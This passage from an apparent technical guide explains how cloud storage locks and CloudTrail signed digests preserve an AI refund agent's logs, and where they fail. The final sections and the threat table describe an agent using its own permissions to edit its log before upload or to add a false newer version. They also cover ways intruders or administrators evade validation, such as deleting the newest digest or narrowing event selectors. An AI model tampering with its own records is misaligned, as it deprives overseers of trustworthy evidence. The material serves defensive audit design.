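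Users with the right permission can shorten or remove the retention policy until somebody applies Bucket Lock, which makes the policy permanent. After that, users can only lengthen the retention period, up to a maximum of 100 years, and nobody can delete the bucket until every object in it has reached the required age.

Google Cloud's Object Retention Lock gives each object its own retain-until time. Its two modes, Unlocked and Locked, correspond to S3's governance and compliance modes, and one of Google's programming interfaces calls them GOVERNANCE and COMPLIANCE. If an object is subject to both a bucket policy and its own lock, Google keeps it until both have ended. The retailer could therefore set a retention period of one year for the whole bucket and a longer one for the logs of disputed refunds.

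Versioning is optional on Google Cloud. If it is off, attempts to delete or replace a protected object fail with an error. If it is on, users can still turn the current version into an older one, as on S3, and the investigator has to look for the original among the older versions.

Neither of Google's locks protects an object's editable metadata. If the harness stored the order number or a hash of the log there, somebody could change it while the log itself stayed locked, so these details belong in the file's content. Azure's container-level policies do protect the metadata that users add to a blob.

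Google recommends keeping a record of changes by combining either lock with its Detailed audit logging mode, which logs the details of Cloud Storage requests and responses.

Google also offers a lock in Cloud Logging, a separate service that stores log entries instead of files. Entries arrive in a log bucket one at a time, so a growing log isn't a problem. According to Google Cloud's *Configure log buckets*, customers can keep entries for between 1 and 3,650 days, and the default is 30. They can lock a log bucket with a command or through the programming interface, but not in the web console. After that, nobody can update or delete the bucket. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Logging V2 API*, nobody can change the retention period of a locked log bucket either, which is stricter than Bucket Lock, where the period can still be extended.

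### The three clouds compared

The table treats each kind of lock separately, since the choice of lock often matters more than the choice of cloud.

| Lock | Who can shorten it | Smallest unit | Adding to a locked log | Record of changes to the lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3 Object Lock | Governance: users with the bypass permission. Compliance: no user | One version of an object | No; a longer file becomes a new version | CloudTrail; changes to single objects are data events, which are off by default |
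| Azure, container level | Unlocked: users who can manage the policy. Locked: no user | A container | Yes, if the customer allows it before locking | Policy audit log, up to seven commands for a locked policy |
| Azure, version level | Unlocked: users who can manage the policy. Locked: no user | One version of a blob | A replacement file becomes a new version | No policy audit log |
| Google Bucket Lock | Before locking: users who can manage the policy. After: no user | A bucket | No; the harness writes new files | Request details, with Detailed audit logging mode |
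| Google Object Retention Lock | Unlocked: authorised users. Locked: no user | One object | No; the harness writes new files | Request details, with Detailed audit logging mode |
| Google locked log bucket | No user | A log bucket | Yes, entry by entry | Bucket details show the lock status and the time of the last change |

"No user" here means nobody who works through the customer's account. The cloud provider's own staff are a separate matter.

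For a single refund agent on Azure, a locked container-level policy with protected appending looks like the best choice, because it protects entries early and has its own audit log. A retailer on AWS would use compliance mode and upload small files often.

### When protection ends

All these locks end on a date that the deployer chooses in advance. On S3, users can delete a version once its retention period ends, but S3 keeps it until somebody asks to delete it or a lifecycle rule applies. In Cloud Logging, Google deletes the entries when their retention period ends. If a customer sued over the refund after 18 months, a log with a 365-day retention period might still be on S3, but it would be gone from Cloud Logging.

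A customer can also end a lock early by closing the account that holds the files. AWS says this is the only way to delete a compliance-mode object before its retention period ends. Only the root user can close a standalone account, but a company with several accounts can close most of them from its management account. AWS emails a confirmation to the root user and keeps the contents for 90 days, during which the customer can reopen the account. After that, AWS deletes the contents.

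Closing an account is therefore a slow and conspicuous way to destroy a log, and it destroys everything else in the account too. If the refund agent, the order database and the logs share an account, the retailer can hardly close it without stopping its business. Many companies keep logs in a separate account, partly because those logs survive if the main account closes. AWS's *Amazon Web Services account closure and trails* confirms that CloudTrail can keep delivering records to a bucket in another account after an account closes. But if an account contains only logs, a dishonest deployer could close it without much inconvenience.

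On Google Cloud, the corresponding step is to shut down the project that contains the bucket. When somebody locks a bucket's retention policy, Google tries to prevent this by placing a lien on the project, which blocks its deletion. But Google Cloud's *Protect projects with liens* describes the block as lasting only until someone removes the lien, and the project's owner has permission to do that. For Object Retention Lock, Google places the lien only "at best effort". For a locked log bucket, the customer has to add the lien.

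The process is also faster than on AWS. Google Cloud's *Delete and restore projects* says that owners have 30 days to restore a project after a shutdown, but that Cloud Storage may delete the project's data after seven days. Google emails the person who started the shutdown and the company's technical contacts, if it has named any. A retailer that relies on Bucket Lock should include someone outside the team that runs the agent among those contacts, and should let few people remove liens.

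Azure won't let a customer delete a storage account that contains a container with a locked policy and at least one blob, but the subscription that pays for the account can still end. Microsoft's *Cancel and delete your Azure subscription* says that storage becomes read-only after a cancellation and that the customer can delete the subscription seven days later. Under its general terms, Microsoft keeps a customer's data for 90 days after the subscription ends and deletes it within the following 90 days.

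Unpaid bills can have the same result without anyone intending it. If AWS suspends an account for non-payment, the customer has 30 days to pay before AWS closes it. The closure becomes permanent 60 days later according to the same page, or 90 days later according to AWS's guide to closing accounts. If AWS suspended the retailer's account on 1 January 2027, the refund log could disappear in April or May, although its lock was supposed to last until December.

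According to Azure's documentation, if a customer doesn't pay, Microsoft's normal data retention terms apply even to data under an active retention policy. Google Cloud warns that it stops services when a billing account closes, and that some resources may then be lost permanently. A bankrupt deployer's logs could therefore be lost just when creditors and customers may want to read them.

A 2025 case that did not involve Object Lock shows how confusing such a closure can be. AWS suspended and then terminated the account of a software engineer named Boudih. Tom's Hardware's *AWS user's data returned* reports that the cause appears to have been a default by another party who paid for the account, but AWS attributed the suspension to a failed verification. Boudih recovered the data after an AWS employee took up the case.

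A lock also doesn't keep a file readable if somebody deletes its encryption key, although Google blocks the destruction of keys it manages for locked objects.

### Settings that look like locks

The most common risk is probably that the deployer never fully switches the lock on. AWS's *Amazon S3 now supports enabling S3 Object Lock on existing buckets* (2023) announced that, from November 2023, companies could turn on Object Lock for buckets they already use. But until somebody sets a default retention period or locks individual versions, every object in the bucket can still be deleted, even though the bucket's settings show Object Lock as enabled.

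On S3, a default retention period applies only to file versions that arrive after it is set. The company has to lock older files itself, which it can do in bulk with AWS's S3 Batch Operations. If the retailer set its default on 2 December, the log of the previous day's refund would still have no lock. On Azure and Google Cloud, a policy on the whole container or bucket would have covered it.

With Azure's version-level policies, a container can have a locked default policy and still hold blobs without a locked policy. Suppose the retailer sets and locks a default policy on a container. A blob inherits that locked policy if the harness uploads it without policy instructions. But the harness can also give a blob its own policy, which stays unlocked until somebody locks it, or upload a blob with no policy at all. Someone who checks only the container's settings would see a locked default in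 all three cases.

When an Azure customer switches storage to a backup region during an outage, policy changes made since the last synchronisation don't carry over. If the retailer locked its policy shortly before the outage, it may have to lock it again in the new region.

The danger in Cloud Logging is locking a log bucket with too short a retention period. If a retailer creates a bucket, accepts the default of 30 days and then locks it, that period becomes permanent. Thirty days would have been enough for the accountants, who asked about the refund after a week, but not for a regulator who asked after two months.

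The remedy in each case is to check the lock on an actual log file, or the retention period of a log bucket, as well as whether the feature is on. For S3, that means checking that the lock is in compliance mode and that its retain-until date is far enough in the future.

### The refund log in two S3 buckets

Suppose the retailer has set up its bucket correctly, with a default retention of 365 days in compliance mode. The harness uploads the refund's log at 14:48 on 1 December. The employee who set the refund limit too high has permission to upload and delete files in the bucket, including particular versions. On 2 December this employee deletes the log, and on 3 December uploads an edited copy under the old name, with 480 dollars in place of 4,800. When the accountants list the versions on 8 December, they find:

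| Version | Created | Refund in the log | Locked until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest | 3 December 2026, 09:10 | 480 dollars | 3 December 2027 |
| Delete marker | 2 December 2026, 17:30 | (no content) | No lock |
| Original | 1 December 2026, 14:48 | 4,800 dollars | 1 December 2027 |

An accountant who simply opened the file would read 480 dollars and might believe it. The lock keeps the original safe but doesn't show which version to trust. Here the creation times show that, because the original arrived a minute after the refund and the edited copy two days later. The default retention also locked the forgery when it arrived, so the employee can't permanently delete it for a year. Of the items in the list, the employee could still remove only the delete marker.

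Suppose the retailer turned on Object Lock but never set a default retention period. The bucket still has versioning, so a simple deletion would leave the original in place. But the original has no retain-until date, so the employee's permission to delete particular versions is enough to permanently erase both the original and the delete marker. The accountants would find one file, with a refund of 480 dollars and a creation date of 3 December.

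A log uploaded on that date, two days after the refund, needs an explanation. If the retailer had switched on data events for the bucket, CloudTrail would also show the deletion and the account that requested it. If the accountants checked the remaining file's lock in S3, they would find no mode or date, so they would know that earlier versions could have been deleted. The payment firm's books would still show 4,800 dollars, but the customer's complaint and the agent's reason for the amount would be lost.

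## How does CloudTrail log file validation work, and what does a passed check prove?

Without a lock on the refund log, the accountants would depend on CloudTrail's record of who deleted it. But CloudTrail also stores its log files in an S3 bucket, so somebody could have edited or deleted those. Log file validation makes such changes detectable. While it is on, CloudTrail delivers signed lists of its log files' hashes, and a reader can check the files against the lists.

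The feature covers the log files that CloudTrail delivers through a trail, a setting that selects events and names a bucket to receive them. It doesn't cover the agent harness's own log, even if the harness stores that log in the same bucket. For the refund, it covers CloudTrail's entry for the function call at 14:47 only if the retailer's trail included data events for that function. Suppose it did, and that the retailer's clocks show UTC, the time standard CloudTrail uses.

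### Digest files

According to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, CloudTrail computes a SHA-256 hash of every log file it delivers. Every hour, it delivers a digest file that lists the last hour's log files and their hashes. The digests are stored in the same bucket as the log files but in a separate folder, so a company can give fewer people access to them.

AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* defines the fields. The values below are invented ones for the hour of the refund.

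| Fields | Value for the refund's hour |
|---|---|
| awsAccountId | The retailer's account number |
| digestStartTime, digestEndTime | 14:01:31 and 15:01:31 |
| digestS3Bucket, digestS3Object | The bucket and file name of this digest |
| digestPublicKeyFingerprint, digestSignatureAlgorithm | A short code that identifies the right public key, and "SHA256withRSA" |
| oldestEventTime, newestEventTime | 13:57:12 and 14:58:40 |
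| previousDigestS3Bucket, previousDigestS3Object | The bucket and file name of the digest that ended at 14:01:31 |
| previousDigestHashValue, previousDigestHashAlgorithm, previousDigestSignature | That digest's hash, "SHA-256", and its signature |
| logFiles | For each log file: bucket, file name, hash, hash algorithm, and the times of its oldest and newest events |

A digest's start and end times refer to when CloudTrail delivered the log files, not when the events happened. An event from 13:57 can therefore appear in a digest that starts at 14:01:31, and an event from 14:59 may not appear until the next digest.

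Each digest contains the hash and signature of the previous one, so the digests form a hash chain. In the toy chain of refunds, anyone could recompute the later hashes after an edit. With CloudTrail, an intruder would also need Amazon's private key to sign the recomputed digests.

### The signed string

CloudTrail doesn't sign the digest file directly. It signs a text of four lines, which AWS's *Custom implementations of CloudTrail log file integrity validation* specifies. For the refund's hour, the text would look like this, with descriptions in place of the long values:

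```
2026-12-01T15:01:31Z
[bucket name]/[full file name of this digest]
[SHA-256 hash of this digest's contents]
[signature of the previous digest]
```

The end time and file name prevent anyone from passing off a genuine digest from another hour or account as this one. The hash covers everything in the digest, including the hashes of the log files. The previous signature links the digest to the one before it. The hash and signature are written in hexadecimal, and a single line break separates the lines. A checking program must reproduce the text exactly, or the signature won't match.

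CloudTrail computes the SHA-256 hash of this text and signs it with RSA, a widely used signature method. It uses a different private key in each AWS Region, a group of data centres in one part of the world. If a trail covers several Regions, each Region produces its own digests, and somebody has to check each Region separately.

CloudTrail stores each digest file's signature in the file's S3 metadata, because adding the signature to the digest itself would change the digest's hash. CloudTrail then copies the signature into the next digest an hour later.

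### Running a check

According to AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail*, validation is on by default for new trails created in the web console. Customers who create trails with AWS's command-line tool or programming interface have to turn it on. The first digest arrives after about an hour.

Once the feature is on, CloudTrail delivers the digests, but a person or a scheduled program has to compare them with the log files. If neither does, the retailer could collect digests for years without learning that a log file had disappeared.

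A check has six steps:

1. Download the newest digest, and confirm that its location in S3 matches the location written inside it.
2. Read the signature from the digest's metadata, and the public key's fingerprint from the digest itself.
3. Request the public keys for that period from CloudTrail in the same Region, and pick the one with the matching fingerprint.
4. Rebuild the four-line text, and use the public key to check the signature against it.
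5. If the signature is valid, decompress each listed log file, compute its hash, and compare the result with the hash in the digest.
6. Move to the previous digest and repeat, until the start of the period or the end of the chain.

CloudTrail's ListPublicKeys operation returns the public keys used in step 3, each with its fingerprint and validity dates. In AWS's sample response, each key is valid for 30 days and the periods overlap, so a request for one afternoon may return several keys.

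The validate-logs command in AWS's command-line tool carries out all six steps. The command needs an online connection, read access to the bucket, and log files that are still where CloudTrail put them, so it can't check copies on a laptop. According to AWS's *validate-logs*, it also downloads every log file in the period each time it runs, so checking a year of logs from a busy account could take a while.

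A company that has moved its logs, or an outside expert who has only copies, can write a separate checking program because the algorithms are public. The expert has to collect the public keys online beforehand. The newest digest's signature is in S3's metadata, so a simple download of the file doesn't include it. Whoever downloads the file can save that signature separately, or the expert can start from the second-newest digest, whose signature is inside the newest one.

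In a lawsuit over the refund, the customer's expert should get the keys from AWS, not the retailer. A retailer that supplied both the logs and the key could have signed false digests with its own key, and every signature would match.

### Three digests around 14:47

Suppose CloudTrail delivers 12 log files an hour for the retailer's account. The log file with the refund call reaches the bucket at 14:51 on 1 December. Three digests cover the afternoon:

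| Digest | Log files delivered between | Log files listed | Contains the signature of |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13:01:31 and 14:01:31 | 12 | The digest before A |
| B | 14:01:31 and 15:01:31 | 12, including the refund call's | A |
| C | 15:01:31 and 16:01:31 | 12 | B |

On 8 December the accountants run validate-logs for the period from 13:30 to 16:00. The command starts with C and works back to A. The results depend on what has happened to the files in the meantime:

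| What happened | Message | Digests valid | Log files valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No error | 3 of 3 | 36 of 36 |
| Somebody edited the refund call's log file | Log file INVALID: hash value doesn't match | 3 of 3 | 35 of 36 |
| Somebody deleted that log file | Log file INVALID: not found | 3 of 3 | 35 of 36 |
| Somebody edited digest B | Digest file INVALID: signature verification failed | 2 of 3 | 24 of 24 |
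| Somebody deleted digest B | Digest file INVALID: not found | 2 of 3 | 24 of 24 |

If somebody edited the log file, the accountants would learn from the message which of the 36 files had changed, but they would have to look elsewhere for the original text and the culprit. If somebody deleted the file, digest B would still list its name, its hash, and the times of its oldest and newest events, so the accountants would know that the missing file covered 14:47.

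The results for a damaged or missing digest are easier to misread. With B gone, the command can't check the 12 log files that B listed, so it leaves them out of the total. The summary then shows 24 of 24 log files as valid, even though the command hasn't checked the file with the refund call. AWS's sample output has the same pattern, with one invalid digest out of 23 and "63/63 log files valid". An auditor therefore has to read the digest count before the log file count.

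If the retailer kept a backup of B, an expert could check it against the hash and signature of B stored in C, and then use it to check the log files. Locking the digest folder's bucket, for example with S3 Object Lock, would make the backup unnecessary.

Digests can also show which version of a locked log file is the original. When an employee uploads an edited file over a locked one, S3 keeps both, and without a digest the accountants have only the creation times to help them decide which to trust. For CloudTrail's log files, they can hash each version, and the one that matches the digest is the one CloudTrail delivered. The validate-logs command doesn't check every version. It requests each file by name, so S3 returns the newest version, and the command reports a mismatch even though the original is still stored.

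If somebody adds a fake log file with a convincing name, showing a colleague's account calling the refund function, validate-logs reports no error. The command only checks files that a digest lists, and no digest lists the fake one. To find out whether CloudTrail delivered a particular file, the accountants have to run the command in verbose mode and look for the file in the output.

### When the newest digest is missing

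The chain exposes a missing digest only if a later digest points to it. In an older release of validate-logs, whose code is in Amazon's *validation.py*, the command lists the digests in the bucket up to one hour after the end of the requested period and starts with the newest one it finds.

Suppose somebody deletes C, and the accountants again ask for 13:30 to 16:00. The digest after C ends at 17:01:31, just outside the range the command searches, so the command would start with B and report that two of two digests and 24 of 24 log files are valid. The only clue would be the summary line showing the period it found results for, which would end at 15:01:31 instead of 16:00. If the accountants asked for the period up to 18:00, the command would start with a later digest, follow the chain back and report C as missing.

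If somebody deleted all the digests in the range, this release would print "No digests found" but still exit with a success code, because it had counted no invalid files. A nightly job that checks only the exit code would record a pass. Counting the digests as well would be safer, since an undisturbed trail should have 24 a day in each Region.

### Starting, empty and final digests

The first digest after a customer switches on validation is called a starting digest. It has no previous digest to refer to, so the five fields describing one are empty, and CloudTrail uses the word "null" in place of the previous signature in the text it signs. CloudTrail also creates a starting digest when a customer switches validation off and on again, or stops and restarts logging. A starting digest partway through a trail's history is therefore a sign that validation or logging was interrupted, and the accountants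 should ask who interrupted it.

CloudTrail delivers a digest even for an hour without activity. This digest has a valid signature and an empty list of log files. If B were empty, the retailer would have signed evidence that CloudTrail delivered no log files between 14:01:31 and 15:01:31. Without empty digests, nobody could tell an hour without activity from an hour whose records someone had removed.

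When somebody stops logging or deletes the trail, CloudTrail delivers a final digest. This digest can list the remaining log files, including the one that records the stop, which then gets the same protection as the others.

If a customer switches off only validation, the log files keep arriving but the chain of digests breaks after one hour. In AWS's example, a customer disables validation at noon on 2 January and enables it again at noon on 10 January, and CloudTrail never creates digests for the log files it delivered in between. If the retailer had switched validation off on the morning of 1 December and on again the next day, the refund call's log file would be in the bucket, but nobody could validate it.

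The older release of validate-logs can describe such a gap incorrectly. When it reaches a starting digest and finds an earlier one, it prints that CloudTrail delivered no log files between the two. That is true if somebody had stopped logging, but if they had only switched off validation, there may be many unchecked log files from that period. The command also doesn't count the gap as a failure. Only a signed empty digest supports the claim that CloudTrail delivered nothing, so a reader who sees this message should look in the bucket for log files from those hours.

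### Late deliveries and backfill digests

According to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files*, CloudTrail delivers events within about five minutes on average, but this time is not guaranteed. *How fast is CloudTrail today* (Cox, 2023) measured the delay over a week in the accounts of one security company, Tracebit. The average was about two and a half minutes, and 99% of events arrived within slightly more than five minutes. Fewer than one event in 3,000 took longer than ten minutes, but the slowest took over 16 hours. Cox expects other workloads to differ.

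If the refund call's log file were delivered 16 hours after the call, at 06:47 on 2 December, it would appear in the digest that ended at 07:01:31 that morning. Accountants who checked only the afternoon of 1 December would get a clean result, find no call at 14:47, and might wrongly conclude that the harness had invented the refund. They should extend the check by at least a day before concluding that.

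Digests can also arrive late. If the retailer made a mistake in the bucket's policy, CloudTrail might be unable to deliver them. It tries again once the retailer fixes the policy, but the digests may arrive out of order, and until they arrive the chain looks broken. A "not found" message can therefore have an innocent cause. The accountants can look up the latest delivery error in the trail's status.

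Sometimes a log file reaches the bucket on time but CloudTrail's processing delays keep it out of that hour's digest. CloudTrail then lists it in a backfill digest, an additional file whose name ends in "_backfill". Until that digest arrives, the checker can't distinguish the genuine log file from a planted one, because no digest lists either.

Backfill digests form a separate chain. The current validate-logs checks the standard chain first, then the backfill chain, and reports a separate count for each. CloudTrail may sign a backfill digest much later than the hour it covers, with a newer key, so the file's metadata includes its creation time to help a checker find the right key. Companies with their own checking programs should make sure these handle backfill digests. The older release of validate-logs would probably misread them, because it reads a digest's time from a fixed position in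 the file name and the added suffix shifts that position.

### What a pass proves

If the check passes, the log file with the refund call hasn't changed since CloudTrail delivered it, unless someone altered it using Amazon's private key. AWS calls undetected changes "computationally infeasible", which is fair for an employee, an intruder or the retailer's management without that key, provided that somebody runs the check and reads the digest count.

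AWS also claims that a validated log file lets a company assert that "particular user credentials performed specific API activity". This is accurate, but credentials don't establish which person or program used them. A pass shows that CloudTrail recorded a call to the refund function at 14:47 under the agent's credentials. Someone who had copied those credentials from the agent's server could have made that call.

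A passed check doesn't prove that CloudTrail recorded every event. The payment firm's transfer of the 4,800 dollars happened outside AWS, so no digest covers it. If a fault made CloudTrail drop an event before writing the log file, the check would still pass, because digests list files, not individual events.

For agents, the most common omission is probably a data event that the customer never selected. If the retailer had left data events off, all 36 log files could pass validation even though none contained the refund call. Before treating the absence of a call as evidence, the accountants should check the trail's settings at 14:47. Changes to those settings are management events, so earlier log files may show them.

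The protection also starts only at delivery. Between 14:47 and 14:51, the record of the refund call exists only inside AWS's systems, where the retailer's staff can neither reach it nor check it. From 14:51 to 15:01:31, the log file is in the bucket without a digest. A later check should still detect an edit made during those ten minutes, because CloudTrail computes the hash for the file it delivers, but a check at 14:55 could not cover the file.

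Finally, a caller can send false information. AWS's *Amazon CloudTrail FAQs* lists the request's parameters among the contents of an event, and CloudTrail records them as the caller sent them. Suppose the harness uploads a file called "refund-4800-approved-by-supervisor" to S3, but no supervisor has approved the refund. With data events on, CloudTrail would record the upload and the file name, and the log file would pass every check. The pass would show that the harness used that name at that time, which can still help the accountants if someone later disputes that the claim came from the harness.

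### CloudTrail Lake

CloudTrail Lake, a feature of CloudTrail, stores events in a database that customers can query. When a customer saves query results to S3, CloudTrail adds a sign file containing a hash of each result file and a signature. AWS's *Validate CloudTrail Lake saved query results* describes a command, `verify-query-results`, that checks the hashes and the signature. The command can also check downloaded copies, which `validate-logs` can't.

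The signature on query results covers less than a digest's signature does. CloudTrail signs only the hashes of the result files, separated by spaces. The signed text doesn't include the query or the time, and the sign file doesn't link to an earlier one. If an employee searched for all function calls except those between 14:40 and 14:50, the results would omit the refund call and still pass validation. Anyone who receives query results should therefore ask for the query too. If somebody deleted the results together with their sign file, no later sign file would reveal the deletion.

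AWS closed CloudTrail Lake to new customers on 31 May 2026. According to AWS's *CloudTrail Lake availability change*, existing customers can keep using it, but it will receive only critical bug fixes and security updates. Trails and their digests are unaffected. AWS recommends moving to CloudWatch, its monitoring service, and lists immutability among the features CloudWatch shares with Lake. The migration guide doesn't mention signed digests for CloudWatch, so a retailer that wants them should keep a trail that delivers to S3.

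### Audit logs on Azure and Google Cloud

Neither Microsoft nor Google appears to offer a comparable signature on its audit logs. Both document access controls and locks in detail, but neither documents a signed digest that a customer could check.

Companies on Azure commonly collect audit logs in an Azure Monitor store called a Log Analytics workspace. Microsoft's *Log Analytics workspace data export in Azure Monitor* explains that nobody can alter data there once it arrives, but that users can purge it. A customer can lock the workspace to block deletions, but Microsoft warns that users can remove this lock. For a "fully tamper-proof" solution, it recommends exporting the data to immutable storage.

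The nearest equivalent on Azure is an add-on that the customer has to install. Microsoft's *Create a managed application to store blob digests* describes this preview application, which hashes each new blob in a connected storage account and keeps digests, each covering one to 16 blobs, in Azure confidential ledger. The ledger is an append-only database that issues a receipt the customer can verify for each entry. Microsoft runs it on hardware designed to keep out even its own staff. On request, the application recalculates the digests from the stored blobs and reports any mismatch.

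Unlike CloudTrail's digests, the application can't show that a blob is what Azure's logging service wrote, because it hashes the blob after it arrives in the customer's storage. But it works for any blob, including the harness's log of the 4,800 dollars and the customer's complaint, which CloudTrail's digests never cover. The retailer should choose SHA-256 over MD5, the other available algorithm, because people have long known how to make two files with the same MD5 hash. The retailer should also restrict access to the application, which needs a role with full control over the blobs it checks.

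Google relies on restrictions to protect its logs. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*, customers can't switch off or exclude administrative activity logs, which always go to a log bucket that Google creates. Much like CloudTrail's data events, logs of access to data are off by default for every service except the database BigQuery. For logs that a company exports to Cloud Storage, Tenable's *2.3 Ensure That Retention Policies on Cloud Storage Buckets Used for Exporting* recommends a locked retention policy, which Google doesn't set by default.

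The lack of a signature matters most when a log leaves the cloud. If the retailer runs on AWS, it can give the customer's expert copies of the log files and digests, and the expert can check them on another computer with AWS's public keys. If it runs on Google Cloud, the expert would have to inspect the original log in the retailer's account or trust that the copy matches it.

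## Which kinds of tampering do these features stop, and which do they miss?

Storage locks and signed digests protect log files only once they reach storage. Someone who wants to hide the $4,800 refund may tamper with the record before then or wait until the protection ends, so the timing of tampering matters at least as much as the choice of feature.

### Four periods in the life of a record

Before the harness writes its entry at 14:47, there is nothing to lock or hash. Someone who controls the harness can make it omit the refund or record an approval that nobody gave, and someone who controls the CloudTrail settings can exclude the refund function from data event logging.

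People can still edit the harness log between the time it is written and the time it is locked. The retailer's harness uploads its log at 14:48, so this period lasts about a minute. An edit during that minute is worse than a later forgery, because the lock then protects the false text for a year and there is no earlier version to contradict it. The retailer has no access to CloudTrail's own entry until it is delivered.

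During the retention period, from 1 December 2026 to 1 December 2027, nobody can erase the locked version through the retailer's account as long as that account stays open. If someone changes a CloudTrail file during that time, the file will no longer match its digest.

After 1 December 2027, anyone with permission to delete file versions can erase the log. The digests still expose an edit to a CloudTrail file, unless someone has deleted the digests. But many companies automatically delete old logs when retention ends, so if somebody erased the refund log on 2 December 2027 to hide the payment, the deletion would look much like routine cleanup unless data events for the bucket showed the request.

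### Six threats

The table assumes that the retailer keeps both the harness log and CloudTrail's files in a bucket with a compliance-mode lock, or the equivalent on another cloud, and that the lock applies as soon as a file arrives. It also assumes that somebody regularly checks the digests.

| Threat | Lock alone | Signed digests alone | Lock and digests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder with stolen credentials | Prevented in stored files. Missed if the intruder stops or narrows the log | Detected in CloudTrail's files, but the original text is lost. Stopping is detected; narrowing is missed | Prevented in stored files. Stopping is detected; narrowing is missed |
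| Ransomware | Prevented, because the gang can't delete locked files | Detected, but the files are gone | Prevented, and the company can check its CloudTrail files |
| Employee with administrator rights | Prevented in stored files. Missed if the employee changes the settings beforehand | Detected in CloudTrail's files, unless the newest digests disappear too | Prevented in stored files. Most changes to settings beforehand are missed |
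| Agent using its own permissions | Prevented after upload. Missed while the log is on the harness's disk | Missed, because no digest covers the harness log | Prevented after upload. Missed before it |
| Faulty or compromised harness | Missed, because the log is false when it arrives | Missed, because no digest covers the harness log | Missed, unless somebody compares the harness log with CloudTrail's |
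| Deployer falsifying its own record | Prevented after upload. Missed if the log is false from the start | Detected in CloudTrail's files if an outsider checks them. Missed in the harness log | Prevented after upload. Missed if the log is false from the start |

Using both features is stronger than using either alone, because the lock preserves the original text of a CloudTrail file and the digests identify it. The lock also protects the newest digests from deletion. Prowler, a tool that checks cloud accounts for weak settings, recommends enabling validation on every trail, protecting the digests with a lock or something similar, granting few permissions on the log bucket, and monitoring the validation results.

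### Intruders who stop or narrow the log

An intruder with a stolen password or access key can do whatever its owner could. If the owner could delete files in the log bucket, a lock still prevents the intruder from erasing the 14:47 entry. Without a lock, digests would reveal the deletion but not prevent it. The main gap that locks and digests leave open is that an intruder who also has permission to change the trail can stop CloudTrail from recording the next step.

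*SCARLETEEL* (Pellitteri, 2023) describes an attack investigated by the security company Sysdig. An intruder got into a company's AWS account through a service exposed to the internet, found more credentials there and copied proprietary software. One of the compromised users had more permissions than necessary, which let the intruder switch off some of the company's CloudTrail logs, so the investigators could not retrieve further evidence of the attack.

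The company had also never switched on data events for its storage. The intruder read more than a terabyte of data, including customer scripts and log files, but without those events the investigators couldn't see which files. A lock or a digest wouldn't have filled this gap in the evidence or the one the intruder caused.

Stopping a log leaves a trace, because the request to stop it is a management event. AWS's *Impair Defenses* lists the event names that an investigator should look for. Four of them concern trails:

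- StopLogging, when somebody stops a trail;
- DeleteTrail, when somebody deletes it;
- UpdateTrail, when somebody changes its settings, including whether validation is on;
- PutEventSelectors, when somebody changes which events it records.

CloudTrail's 90-day history shows these events one Region at a time. If somebody stopped a trail on the day of the refund, that event would drop out of the history on 1 March 2027, so an investigator who began in April would need a stored log file that included the request. GuardDuty, AWS's threat-detection service, may also raise an alert when somebody deletes or changes a trail.

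Excluding some events from a log is harder to notice than stopping the log entirely. When logging stops, the digests stop too, so anyone who counts them will see the gap. But if an intruder with permission to change the event selectors excludes the refund function from 14:40 to 15:00, log files and hourly digests keep arriving and pass validation, even though the refund call is missing. The main evidence is the two PutEventSelectors events, at 14:40 and 15:00.

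An intruder can also stop a trail from recording management events. Later changes to settings appear only in the 90-day history, unless another trail records them. The software company Elastic publishes a detection rule for this, *AWS CloudTrail Management Events Disabled via PutEventSelectors*, which runs every five minutes. Elastic calls the change a known step before data theft. *Disable or Modify Tools*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, also mentions switching off multi-Region logging and validation settings.

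The best defence is to let very few people change a trail. AWS recommends service control policies, which set the maximum permissions that users in a company's accounts can have. It also suggests a rule that switches CloudTrail back on automatically, but this can't recover events that went unlogged while it was off. If logging stopped at 14:40 and restarted at 14:50, the refund call made in between would still be missing.

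If somebody switches off the harness's own log, there may be no management event. The retailer could set an alarm for late uploads, which would catch a complete stop in logging but not a harness that leaves out selected refunds.

### Ransomware

Ransomware gangs make a victim's data unavailable and demand payment. According to Google Cloud, all major gangs were still deleting logs and backups in late 2025 to hinder recovery and investigation.

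Microsoft's *Storm-0501's evolving techniques lead to cloud-based ransomware* (2025) describes an attack that storage locks partly blocked. A criminal group that Microsoft calls Storm-0501 took over an administrator's account at a large company, gained full control of its Azure environment, copied its data and started deleting storage accounts and backups. Some deletions failed because of immutability policies, which are Azure's write-once locks, and resource locks, a separate protection against accidental changes.

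The group then deleted several of these protections and continued. Nobody can delete a locked immutability policy, so those it deleted were presumably unlocked. A retailer that had tested its policy but forgotten to lock it could have lost its refund log in such an attack. Where the group could not delete the policies, it encrypted the data and deleted the key, but Azure lets customers recover deleted keys for 90 days by default.

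Digests alone would be little help, because the victim already knows from the ransom demand that something is wrong, and digests can identify the missing CloudTrail files but can't bring back their contents. If the company restores its logs from a backup, it can use the digests to check that the restored files are the ones CloudTrail delivered.

### Administrators who plan ahead

An administrator can do most of what an intruder can, often as part of the job. Nickolas Sharp was his employer's AWS cloud administrator, according to *Former Employee Of Technology Company Charged With Stealing Confidential Data*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. He used a service that masked his network address, but an internet outage at his home briefly exposed it. He later planted news stories claiming that an unidentified attacker had gained root access to the company's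 AWS accounts.

In a case like this, a network address in an old log entry can matter more than the account name, since several people may be able to use the same account. Shortening log retention, as Sharp did, can remove such an entry. On a bucket with a compliance lock, a shorter default retention period would affect only files that arrive later. For CloudWatch logs, AWS lists PutRetentionPolicy as the event recorded when someone changes the retention period.

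A lock therefore works much better against a cover-up attempted after the fact than against a planned fraud. If an employee set the refund limit too high by mistake and tried to hide it the next day, they could no longer alter or delete the log. If the employee planned to share in the money, they could make the trail record less, shorten the default retention or change the harness before 14:47. Changes to the trail and the bucket produce management events. A change to the harness may appear only in the retailer's own software records, which the same employee might also administer.

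### An agent with access to its own log

An agent's tools run under an account, and the agent can do whatever that account allows. If the refund agent can edit files on the machine where the harness keeps its log, it could change the 14:47 entry before upload. A compliance lock prevents the agent from erasing the uploaded version. But if the agent can upload files to the bucket, it could still add a false newer version.

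The simplest protection is to give the agent no access to the log. The retailer could run the agent's tools under one account and upload the logs under another. The second account would need permission to add files but not to delete them. The tools and the uploader should run on separate machines, or the agent might still be able to reach the log on the harness's disk.

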